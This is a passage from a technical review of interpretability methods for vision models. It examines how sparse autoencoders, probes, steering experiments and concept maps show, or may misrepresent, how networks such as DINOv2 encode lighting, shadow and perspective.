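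The researchers then looked at images where these register features were strong. The features seemed to follow properties of the whole picture, including lighting style, motion blur, artistic style, wide-angle distortion and caustics (the bright patterns light makes after passing through water or glass). They did not correspond to objects or regions.

Counts over 1.4 million images give strong evidence of where these features are active, but the evidence for what they mean is weaker because it comes from inspection. An "illumination" feature could equally be a feature for night-time streets or concerts, which are distinctive in many ways besides their lighting. A register token also has no location in the image, so no heat map can show which part of the scene the feature depends on. Photographs of the same room under 25 lights, like those in the relighting experiments, would help test the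 interpretation, because an illumination feature should change with the light and respond similarly to the same light in different rooms.

The large number of register features is also hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues argue that position alone can't explain the variety of these features. But register tokens may occupy a different part of activation space from patch tokens. The SAE would then need separate features for them even if both kinds of token encoded the same properties.

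### Depth features that only DINOv2 has

An SAE trained on one model can't show whether other models have the same features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share z, the list of feature strengths. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting z to reconstruct the activations of all three. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, which encourages each feature to mean the same thing in every model.

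To find features specific to one model, they again used entropy, this time over models instead of positions, and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. A feature active equally often in all three models scores 1, one split evenly between two scores 0.63, and one active in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. The shared features included colours such as yellow and blue, simple curves, and the texture of brown grass.

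Few features were specific to one model, but those active only in DINOv2 tended to relate to depth and 3D shape. Some were active along edges running towards a vanishing point, and others responded to scenes viewed at an angle, slopes rising into the background or groups of objects at different distances. Still others marked the top faces of boxes or the corners of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these features result from DINOv2's training on different crops and masked patches.

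None of the DINOv2 features described concerns shadow or illumination, so these features support the perspective family in Fel and colleagues' results but not the shadow family. They also don't establish that the other two models lack information about perspective. A shared dictionary of limited size favours features that help reconstruct all three models' activations, and SigLIP might encode perspective in a form that this dictionary doesn't isolate. A linear probe trained on SigLIP alone would test this better.

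### Steering image generators

In an image generator, researchers can change a feature and see how the picture changes. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that needs only one or a few denoising steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi describe the features those SAEs found as highly interpretable, but point out that a one-step model can't be used to study when during denoising each property of a picture becomes fixed. They therefore used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising.

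Tinaz and colleagues trained each SAE on the change that one block of the network makes to its input. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing programs to outline and label the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's heat map overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. This method handles far more images than the one in *One-Step is Enough*, where a vision-language model summarised a few dozen images per feature. But the labels are all names of objects, so a feature for soft light from a window would presumably be labelled "window" or "curtain", or have no label at all.

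The features predicted a picture's layout early. After the network's first pass, when its estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable, features from its middle block located the objects in the prompt with an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the halfway point.

For the interventions, Tinaz and colleagues added the dictionary entry f_c for a feature c to the activations:

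Δ′ = Δ + β f_c

Here Δ is the block's original output and β sets the strength. They added f_c to Δ instead of editing z and decoding it, because decoding would introduce the SAE's reconstruction errors. To move an object (a bee, a book or a dog), they added its features in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature across the whole picture, corresponding to cartoons, paintings or beach scenes.

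| Stage of denoising | Adding an object's features in one quarter | Adding a style feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves there | The layout changes, but the style does not appear |
| Middle | The layout stays the same, with some distortion | The style appears and the layout stays the same |
| Late | Only small local details change | Only minor details of texture change |

These results are good evidence that layout becomes fixed before style. The early failure of the style edits is less conclusive, because the early feature may not have represented cartoons. Each stage has its own SAE, so the researchers had to find a counterpart of the cartoon feature in the early dictionary. They matched features by name, but the names are lists of objects, which don't describe style well.

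None of the six targets was a lighting feature, and it isn't clear which of the table's columns lighting would resemble. An overall warm or dim tone could behave like a style and remain adjustable halfway through, but the position of a cast shadow is part of the layout, which becomes fixed early. Steering a lighting feature at the middle stage might therefore darken the picture without moving its shadows.

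According to the last row, only minor details of texture can change late in the process. This doesn't mean the network starts to encode texture then, because adding the beach feature in the middle stage already gave surfaces a sandy texture.

### When "shadow" means "dark and near the bottom"

Suppose a feature's strength on an image patch is 1 if the patch is dark, plus 1 if it is near the bottom of the picture. The strongest patches, at 2, are both dark and low. If 80% of such patches in ordinary photographs are cast shadows (an invented figure), about seven of the nine strongest images will show one, and "shadow" will look like an excellent label. But the feature also has a strength of 2 on a black doormat near the bottom of the picture. On a shadow high on a wall its strength is only 1, the same as on sunlit pavement near the bottom.

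Mixtures like this are likely for two reasons. First, three features in Fel and colleagues' dictionary were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image, so the activations contain information about height that a feature could encode. Second, mixing lets the dictionary use fewer entries for reconstruction. If darkness and low position usually occur together, representing both with one entry instead of two leaves seven of the eight entries for everything else, rather than six.

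*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls this merging feature composition and lists two other common failures. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several features, such as separate ones for shadows on grass and on concrete. In feature absorption, a general feature misses some cases that more specific features cover. For example, a shadow feature might not activate on the shadows of people because a "person's shadow" feature covers them. The images that activate the general feature most strongly would not reveal this gap.

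Finding the input that most strongly activates a feature can show that the feature's name is misleading. The "brown grass" feature in Thasarathan and colleagues' dictionary activates on grass in photographs. But when they optimised images to maximise it, the images for some of the models also contained birds, which suggests that animals also contribute to the feature.

A label can also be right about the content but wrong about how much of the image the feature depends on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature named "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to the texture of its fur. They take two crops of an image, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically, and compare the feature's heat maps over the area the crops share. The pixels there are identical, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. If the feature depends only on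 local content, its heat map over the shared area should stay the same. The score is the distance activity would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared area and averaged over five images.

Ro and colleagues applied this to SAEs trained on CLIP. They found a large group of features with low scores and smaller groups with high ones. Removing each group in turn and retraining probes for classification, segmentation and depth suggested that low-scoring features carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones carry information about the whole scene. A very low score for a supposed shadow feature would suggest that it responds to dark patches rather than to shadows. But a feature that depended on the lamp and the object blocking it could also score low, because a shift of one patch leaves both in nearly the same places.

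### Testing a feature's name on new images

A correct explanation of a feature should predict how strong the feature will be on images that weren't used to write the explanation. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* with GPT-5.6-Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They gave the model some evidence about a feature and two new images that DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 represents similarly. The model then had to choose the image on which the feature was stronger, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

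The evidence included images where the feature was strong, images where it was weak, and the results of interventions. In each intervention, the researchers scaled the feature's strength up or down in the patch tokens and used a separate decoder to turn the edited tokens back into a picture. The table gives DINOv3's accuracy on two sets of bird photographs, one set of car photographs, and ImageNet.

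| Evidence | NABirds (%) | CUB (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strong images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strong images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strong and weak images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The written descriptions did worst on the birds and cars. They summarise the strong images, which is how most SAE features get their names. With both encoders, adding weak images to the strong ones helped in every case, by up to 6.9 percentage points. For a shadow feature, the most useful weak images would be near misses, such as a black doormat or a shadow on a ceiling.

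Interventions added less, but they can separate properties that always appear together. One feature responded strongly to birds with pale tail feathers, many of them in flight, so it could have represented the pose rather than the colour. Increasing the feature's strength turned the tail white in the decoded picture. This is evidence that the feature represents colour, although the decoder could have introduced part of the change. Gu and colleagues checked whether such edits changed a patch feature in the intended direction, and found that they did only 64.4% of the time.

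Another of their experiments shows why changes in lighting need to be interpreted with particular caution. They tried to strengthen a feature of the class token by shifting the patch tokens directly along the feature's gradient. Even small shifts greatly changed the illumination across the decoded picture but did not strengthen the feature. A picture may therefore brighten after an intervention because the decoder received activations unlike those it was trained on, even if the feature has nothing to do with light.

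The accuracy figures may not apply to lighting features, because Gu and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or had more than 20% of their activity in the background. A feature for daylight would be active on far more than 0.1% of images, and most shadows on the ground are in the background.

### Checking features against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with labels people gave to images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries on whole-image features from CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, they selected up to three SAE features that together were active on the labelled images and inactive on the others. The labels named objects in everyday scenes and the colour, shape and pattern of birds' body parts. None described lighting, but patterns such as "striped belly" are a form of texture.

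A good match can still come from something that accompanies the label. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one property at a time, such as a plain belly to a striped one, and measured whether the matched features responded:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the change in the share of images on which the features for the added property are active, and Δ_rem is the same change for the removed property. If the share rises by 60 percentage points for the "striped" features and falls by 30 for the "plain" features, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9.

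Klotz and colleagues found that a larger dictionary can match the labels better but respond less to the edits. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's features for birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked in much smaller dictionaries and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the matches levelled off between 512 and 1,024 entries, and the responses of three of the four types of SAE eventually declined. A bigger dictionary offers more chances to find a feature that happens to fit a label. Fel and colleagues' dictionary is about eight times larger than the largest one in this test, but they trained it on individual tokens and far more images, so it may not show the same decline.

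At every size, linear probes trained on the labels matched them much better than the SAE features did. The model could still have a linear representation of shadow even if no SAE feature corresponds to it.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) replaced the human labels with a language model. They trained three types of SAE on three encoders, including DINOv2, with three sets of images. To test each feature, they divided images into a 4 by 4 grid and had another model caption each square. The language model read the captions and the feature's strengths for five images, proposed a concept, and then predicted the strengths for ten more images from their captions alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

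The SAEs accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. A low reconstruction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that people or language models can understand the features. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one combination, the score fell to −0.01, so the captions do provide information. The model's scores agreed moderately with those of human participants (correlation 0.62), but this comparison used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

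This method is likely to underrate lighting features. Chiaburu and colleagues asked the captioning model to describe texture, shapes and colours, without mentioning light. A feature that tracked shadows perfectly could get a poor score because the captions described the shadows as "dark grey, smooth". Cutting the image into squares also separates many shadows from the objects that cast them.

### Different runs, different features

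Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can end up with different dictionaries, as Fel and colleagues note. If a shadow feature appears in one run but not in the next, it is hard to treat it as a discovery about the vision model. They therefore used an archetypal SAE, which requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations:

d_k = Σ_j s_kj c_j

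The c_j are 128,000 typical activations, found by grouping similar activations together. The weights s_kj are zero or more and add up to 1, so a dictionary entry might be 70% of one typical activation and 30% of another. According to Fel and colleagues, this constraint makes the dictionary reproducible and keeps its entries close to activations that DINOv2 produces.

The restriction may work better for objects than for light. The paired photographs in the previous section isolate shadow using the difference between two activations, which need not be a weighted average of real activations. The nearest permitted entry may be an average of many shaded patches, which includes shadow along with anything else those patches share, such as pavement or a low position in the frame. Such an entry could appear in every run and still be mislabeled as shadow alone.

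Training conditions also affect which features an SAE learns. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately, counting two entries as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. Only 38% of the shared features had a match for the label-trained transformer, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random vectors produced no matches, so the overlap is not due to chance, but most of the features depended on the training setup.

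A further control is to leave either the SAE or the vision model untrained. Klotz and colleagues tested an untrained SAE, and the response to edits dropped almost to zero, which shows that training the SAE matters. An untrained vision model would also be a useful baseline, as it is for probes. If an SAE trained on its activations also produced a feature whose most strongly activating images all showed shadows on the ground, finding such a feature in DINOv2 would be poor evidence that DINOv2 had learned anything about light.

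## Whether lighting is encoded as a continuous quantity or as separate features

Lighting usually changes gradually, as when a shadow changes direction and length while the sun crosses the sky. A model could represent this with activations that also change gradually, or with a separate feature for each of a few kinds of light, such as side light and backlight. An SAE is poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities because it returns separate features in both cases.

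### Eight features from one circle

Suppose a layer holds the direction of the light, θ, as two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). As the light travels once around the scene, the activation travels once around a circle. Suppose also that an SAE has eight dictionary entries, which point in directions 45° apart, and can use only one at a time. If the nearest entry is at an angle δ from the activation, the best reconstruction misses this share of the activation's squared length:

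unexplained share = sin² δ

The nearest entry is never more than 22.5° away, so the share lost is at most sin²(22.5°), or about 15%. The average over all directions is about 5%, which would count as a good reconstruction. Anyone who looked at the images for each entry would find eight clear lighting features, such as "light from the left" and "light from behind", each covering an arc of 45°, even though the model represents lighting direction as a single circle that the dictionary has divided into eight parts.

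Two active dictionary entries together can reconstruct the activation without error. If the light direction is 10° from one entry and 35° from the next, adding the two entries with strengths of 0.81 and 0.25 gives exactly the right activation, although a real SAE's one-layer encoder can only approximate these strengths. A low reconstruction error therefore can't show whether the eight features are separate in the model or only in the dictionary.

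A second SAE could have its eight entries halfway between those of the first and reconstruct the circle just as well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is one reason SAEs with different random starting points find different features.

### Directions, curves and regions

SAEs are based on a linear account of representation, in which each concept is a direction and an activation is the sum of a few of these directions. In the usual formal version, there must be many more directions than dimensions, the directions must be nearly perpendicular, and only a few can be active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can meet all three conditions even if its entries don't match any concept people would recognise.

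The linear account allows for continuous quantities, since the strength along a direction can take any value. That would suit the brightness of a lamp, but it suits an angle less well, because a scale of strengths has two ends and an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn.

Most SAEs also can't give a feature a negative strength, so they need two features to represent an axis with two opposite ends. Fel and colleagues found pairs of features in their DINOv2 dictionary that point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. They interpret each pair as the two ends of one axis. If DINOv2 had an axis from left-lit to right-lit, the SAE would probably split it into two features.

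Bhalla and colleagues study an alternative in which a concept can be a manifold, meaning a curved family of activations that takes up only a few dimensions. The circle above is the simplest closed example. An activation is then the sum of one point from each manifold that is active. They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In compact capture, the same small group of entries is active everywhere on the manifold, and only their strengths change.
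- In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch, like the eight entries with one active at a time.
- In dilution, many overlapping entries are active, and no small group of them covers the whole manifold.

They tested this on artificial activations made from known circles, spheres and other shapes. An SAE with 512 entries came closest to compact capture when about four entries were active at a time, and it moved towards dilution as that number rose. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, and found dilution for concepts such as temperature and years. Some entries responded to years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade. This experiment used text, so it shows how SAEs can represent a continuous quantity but not how vision models encode light.

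Fel and colleagues propose yet another account, in which concepts are regions around landmark activations. Each activation is a sum of weighted averages, and each average has its own group of landmarks:

x = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij a_ij, where z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1 for each i

Here a_ij is landmark j in group i, and the sum over i includes only the few active groups. One group might contain animals and another positions in the image. The weighted averages of a group's landmarks fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum. The idea comes partly from attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

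Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary:

- Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the area where real activations lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stay close to it.
- Weighted averages of only ten landmarks per image reconstruct the tokens at least as well as their SAE does.
- The landmarks form clusters that tend to be active together.

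The first finding fits curved manifolds at least as well as convex regions. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside it. Explaining the result with convex regions therefore requires a further assumption, such as that different tokens use different groups of landmarks. The second finding is also less striking if the ten landmarks are specific to each image, because the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images.

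A model could represent lighting as a point on a circle of directions or as a point in a filled disc, where distance from the centre represents how one-sided the light is. Of the two, only the disc can represent two lamps shining from opposite sides at once, or an overcast sky that lights a scene from almost everywhere. An experiment that uses only one lamp at a time could not distinguish the circle from the disc.

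DINOv2 may encode the same quantity differently at different depths. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict each patch's position in the image. In early layers, the position code spans many dimensions, and the decoders identify a patch's position almost perfectly. Their accuracy drops sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers the code has shrunk to a smooth two-dimensional surface, much like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The encoding of light direction could change in the same way, so a result from one layer may not hold in the next.

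### What each type of SAE assumes

The type of SAE also affects which features appear. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows where in activation space an entry can be active in each type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative scores to zero, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, an entry competes with the others and is active within a range of angles. The paper also introduces SpaDE, an SAE whose entries are points in activation space and which activates the points nearest to the input.

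Suppose the light has a strength r as well as a direction, and the layer holds (r cos θ, r sin θ). The three types could then produce different features from the same code:

- A ReLU entry for light from the left, with a threshold of 0.71, is active within 45° of its preferred direction when r is 1, and within about 69° when r is 2. Brighter light seems to make the feature less selective.
- A TopK entry with no added constant covers the same range of angles whether the light is bright or dim.
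- SpaDE could have one entry for dim light from the left and another for bright light from the left, because those activations are far apart.

Hindupur and colleagues showed similar effects with artificial clusters of points. They scored each entry by F1, which is 1 when the entry picks out all of a cluster's points and no others, and falls as it misses points or includes others. ReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions.

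In a test on DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet categories, SpaDE's best entries matched the categories more closely than the other types' best entries did. But categories such as "French horn" and "gas pump" have no natural order, so this test doesn't show which type would handle a continuous quantity best.

### Curve detectors

The best-studied example in a vision model is curve direction. In InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), some neurons in an early layer respond to curves that face a particular way. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented synthetic curves at many angles and plotted each neuron's response around a circle. Each neuron's plot forms a petal pointing in the direction that neuron responds to most strongly.

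The petals in the plot left gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found features that fill several of these gaps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of plot for curve detectors in vision transformers, so curve detectors also occur outside convolutional networks.

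Gorton also found features that respond to brightness gradients. One neuron that earlier researchers couldn't classify split into several features, some of which respond to gradients in different directions. A brightness gradient is about the simplest sign of shading, so a family of these features may be the closest thing the network has to curve detectors for light. Gorton presents them as selected examples and did not test whether they cover every direction.

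The number of features also depends on the SAE's settings. Another neuron responds to two very different curves. Gorton's SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both, but the feature for both weakened as the penalty on active features increased.

*Structuring Sparsity* argues that the separate petals are an artefact and that InceptionV1 has one continuous manifold for curves. The paper uses a block-sparse featurizer, which is like an SAE except that its dictionary is made of small groups of directions, called blocks. The featurizer keeps the blocks with the largest overall strength and lets every direction inside them vary freely. A block's overall strength measures how much of a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is.

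A single block was active for curves at every angle. As the angle θ made a full turn, the block's activation traced a closed loop, and three components accounted for 89% of its variation:

| Component | Share of variation (%) | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| (cos θ, sin θ) | 59 | 360° |
| (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) | 18 | 180° |
| (cos 3θ, sin 3θ) | 12 | 120° |

The simplicity of this loop is more informative than the fact that it closes. Small changes in an image cause small changes in the network's activations, so turning a curve through 360° has to produce a closed loop of some kind.

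The argument that the petals are an artefact is stronger for the SAE features than for the neurons. The neurons are part of the network, and each responds to only a narrow range of angles, whatever tool a researcher uses. Many separately tuned neurons seem to encode a continuous angle together, so whether the encoding is continuous or separate would depend on whether one considers the whole layer or a single neuron.

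### Lighting blocks in DINOv3

The same paper applies block-sparse featurizers to DINOv3 and finds two blocks that follow the light. Blocks have some advantages over single directions for this purpose. On artificial manifolds, one block recovered between 93% and 97% of a manifold's variation, compared with about 53% for an entry of a TopK SAE. There is a risk that blocks impose the opposite answer and make separate features look continuous, so the researchers also measured how many dimensions each block really uses. Their measure is the stable rank:

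stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the spread of the block's activations along their main direction, and σ₂ and the rest are the spreads along the directions perpendicular to it. A straight line through the origin has a stable rank of 1, and an evenly covered circle has a stable rank of 2. In DINOv3 the average stable rank was between 2 and 4, even for blocks with room for 16 dimensions. So a typical block contains more than one direction, although several separate features sharing a block would also raise its stable rank.

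To find lighting blocks, the researchers used their renders of twelve 3D models under a moving sun, at heights from 15° to 90°. They ranked the blocks by how closely their activations varied with the sun's position. One block's activation varied with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another's with the amount of cast shadow in the image. Both blocks were active for all twelve models, which included a cow and a teapot. The sunlight block's overall strength rose and fell with the true amount of sunlight at every sun height.

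This is good evidence that DINOv3 encodes the amount of light by degrees across different objects. It is weaker evidence for a lighting manifold, because the overall strength of a block is a single number, and one ordinary SAE entry could also follow the amount of sunlight. The paper claims that an SAE would split the lighting into many features, but its lighting results don't include an SAE for comparison. To show a circle of light directions, the position within the block would have to trace a circle as the sun went around, but the researchers report only that positions are ordered by degree of illumination.

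They also used the same renders to choose the two blocks and to measure the match, which probably makes the match look somewhat better than it is. Repainting the rendered models in lighter and darker colours would be a useful test, because a block that responds to bright pixels would respond to white paint as well as sunlight.

### Smooth pictures and ordered codes

Image generators can change lighting gradually. In StyLitGAN, for example, increasing one offset gradually turns a well-lit room into a dim one with its lamp on. These gradual changes don't show that the lighting codes are in order, because a generator turns small changes in its input into small changes in the picture. Almost any path between two codes will therefore look smooth, even if the codes are unrelated.

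Suppose a model has three unrelated vectors for light from the left, front and right. An image generated from half the left vector and half the right vector may show two faint shadows, one on each side of the object. If the model instead encoded the directions in order, the lamp would pass the front as it moved from left to right, and the halfway image would show one shadow pointing straight back. Both sequences look smooth and physically possible, since the first resembles one lamp dimming while another brightens, so researchers would have to measure the angle and number of shadows in the intermediate images to tell them apart.

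The training loss can also directly determine how the codes are arranged. In the relighting system of Xing and colleagues, one term of the loss spreads the lighting codes evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, so finding them on a curved surface would not show how a network arranges light without that term. A linear blend of two codes also leaves the sphere's surface. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular codes of length 1 has a length of about 0.71.

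A similar problem affects models that receive the light as an explicit input, such as *TokenLight*, which represents a lamp with tokens. If moving the lamp a little moves the shadow a little, the model has learned to follow a continuous instruction, but the order of the positions was already in the numbers that the developers supplied.

A stricter test would keep a text-to-image model frozen and train only a small network that converts a lighting angle into a token. Researchers would leave some angles out of training, then use the model to generate images lit from those angles. Correctly placed shadows would suggest that the frozen model already connects neighbouring light directions.

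### Models with discrete codes

Some models use discrete codes by design. VQGAN's encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each position in the grid can take only as many values as the codebook has entries, so two slightly different levels of shading may end up with the same code.

The grid as a whole can still record lighting in fairly fine detail. With only two entries, "lit" and "shaded", a row of 16 patches can mark 17 positions of a shadow's edge. The grid can preserve gradual shading in a similar way, much as a newspaper photograph gives the impression of grey using only black dots.

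VQGAN scored lower than the other models at matching shadows to objects, but its training data and architecture also differ from theirs, so the score can't be attributed to the codebook. The activations inside its transformer are also continuous vectors. Researchers could isolate the effect of discrete codes by training the same autoencoder on the same images with and without a codebook, then probing both versions for the direction of the light. Probing just before and after the codebook step would show how much information that step removes.

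DINOv2 is a less clear case. It is trained to match a teacher's scores for about 128,000 prototypes with its output for the whole image, and for another 128,000 with its output for masked patches. Fel and colleagues argue that this encourages activations that are mixtures of landmarks. But the scores are graded, so training doesn't force an activation to belong to only one prototype.

### Testing for an ordered code

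A regression probe can help distinguish these encodings if researchers hold out a range of angles. They could render scenes with the light's angle θ varying in 5° steps, then train a linear probe to predict cos θ and sin θ, leaving out angles between 60° and 120°. If the layer contains (cos θ, sin θ), the probe will be correct at 90° despite having no training examples from that range. If the layer instead has a separate feature for each 45° sector, the feature for light around 90° will never be active during training, so the probe can't learn a weight for it and will predict incorrectly at that angle.

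A test that leaves out single lighting angles would be too easy to pass, because separate features with overlapping ranges can fill small gaps. Widening the gap in steps would show how far each feature's range extends. A drop in accuracy as the angles get closer together would not distinguish separate features from a continuous code, because noise in a continuous code has the same effect.

The test scenes also need to be new. If the perpendicular to a matte surface points in direction φ, the direct light on it is proportional to

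cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

For a fixed scene, φ doesn't change, so every directly lit matte pixel is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. A linear probe on the raw pixels could therefore pass the held-out test in that scene, at least where there are no shadows or highlights. The weights depend on the shape and albedo of each surface, so they don't carry over to other scenes.

A probe can also fail on a continuous code. If a layer contains only (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), like the second component of the curve block, a linear probe for cos θ may recover nothing. Such a code is plausible for light because lamps on opposite sides of an object cast shadows along the same line. The layer would then encode that line but not which side the light comes from. Fitting probes for 2θ and 3θ as well as θ would detect such a code.

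To find out whether the model uses the order, researchers would have to move an activation along the curve. They could average the activations for each light direction over many scenes to get a curve p(θ), and then edit an activation x as follows:

x′ = x + p(θ + Δ) − p(θ)

If a generator uses an ordered code, the shadow in its picture should turn by Δ. For comparison, researchers could move the activation in a straight line from one side of the circle to the other. The picture should deteriorate near the centre if the model uses only the circle. If the model also uses the area inside it, activations at the centre should produce soft, even light or two opposite lamps.

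Researchers have made edits of this kind, but not for light. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations along a curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", and the probabilities of its answers changed gradually. *Structuring Sparsity* set blocks in the image generator SDXL to different positions, which produced different versions of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. The paper relied on example pictures to judge these results, and it assumed, without measuring, that the edited activations stayed within the normal range.

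Bhalla and colleagues also suggest why editing a single SAE feature often works badly. In the circle example, pushing an activation along one of the eight entries moves it in a straight line that soon leaves the circle. If editing a lighting feature fails to move a shadow, the feature may therefore still be part of a code the model uses.

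## Concept maps and when they mislead

A concept map shows where in an image a concept vector, unit or SAE feature is active. Researchers use these maps to name features and to persuade readers that the names are right. A map that closely matches a cast shadow can be convincing but misleading, because a feature that responds to any dark patch would produce much the same map. A map can also be bright where the concept is absent.

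### From scores to a heat map

To make a map from a vision transformer, a researcher scores the activation a_i of each patch token against the concept vector v:

s_i = v · a_i

For an SAE feature, the score is how strongly the feature activates on that token. The researcher then arranges the scores on the patch grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and picks a threshold above which a patch counts as marked. Each step can distort the map, even if the vector is reliable.

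A token's score on a concept map depends on the length of its activation as well as its direction. Suppose the concept vector v has length 1. If an ordinary token's activation has length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, the token scores 30. A token whose activation has length 500 and a similarity of only 0.1 scores 50, so it looks brighter on the map although it barely matches the concept. Dividing each activation by its length prevents this, but it can also hide real differences in how strongly a concept is present.

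A concept map shows only the scores that belong to image patches. In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 model, each feature has 261 scores. Of these, 256 fill a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and the other five belong to the class token and the four register tokens. A feature that is active only on register tokens, as the apparent illumination features are, therefore has a blank map however strong it is.

Enlarging the grid adds detail that the scores don't contain. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 256 patches is 14 pixels wide. If one patch scores 1 and its neighbour 0, smooth enlargement creates a gradual transition about 14 pixels wide between their centres. This only blurs the outline on a map of a dog, but on a map of a shadow it looks like a soft shadow edge, even if the real edge is sharp.

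The threshold can change which parts of a shadow the map includes. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) marked the patches that scored above the average for their image. Suppose the core of a shadow scores 1, its soft edge 0.6 and the lit floor 0. If the core covers 10% of the image and the edge 20%, the average is 0.22, and the map includes the edge. If the core covers 50% and the edge still covers 20%, the average is 0.62, and the map excludes the edge although its score hasn't changed. This rule also nearly always marks something, even in an image with no shadow, because some patches score above the image's average. Network Dissection avoids the problem by using one threshold for each unit across the whole dataset.

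### Maps from diffusion transformers

Helbling and colleagues make their maps from FLUX, whose attention layers process words and image patches together. They add an extra token for each concept that the user names, such as "cat" or "sky". These concept tokens draw information from the image patches and from one another, but the patches draw nothing from them, so the picture stays the same. Each attention layer then outputs a vector o_x for every patch and a vector o_c for every concept, and the score of concept c at patch x is

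share(x, c) = exp(o_x · o_c) / Σ_k exp(o_x · o_k)

The sum runs over all the named concepts, so the shares at each patch add up to 1. The final map averages the shares over the last 10 of 18 layers.

The method also works on photographs, which the researchers encode and mix with noise before running them through the network once. They tested it on 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, giving it the correct category and a few background concepts such as "grass" each time. The maps' average overlap (IoU) with hand-drawn outlines was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention between words and patches and 69.4% for attention maps from DINO. On photographs with several categories of object, the new method led ordinary attention by more, scoring 51.4% to 27.0%.

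All these categories are things with outlines, and the formula suits them better than it suits light. Suppose a patch of shaded floor has a dot product of 2 with "shadow" and 1 with "floor". The share for "shadow" is then 0.73. If the user names "carpet" instead of "floor", and its dot product is 3, the share for "shadow" falls to 0.27, even though the patch and the network haven't changed. A shaded carpet is both carpet and shadow, but the shares have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. This competition does help with objects, since dropping it lowered the average IoU on the first test from 71.0% to 65.0%.

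### A bright patch can depend on something elsewhere

A bright patch in a concept map means only that the token at that position represents the concept. Attention mixes information between patches, so the evidence for the concept may be elsewhere in the image.

The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 are an extreme case. For several ImageNet categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active across much of the background but not on the animal, and this background activity disappeared when the animal was missing from the image. Fel and colleagues describe the feature's meaning as "not the object, but the object exists", though on a heat map it looks like a background detector.

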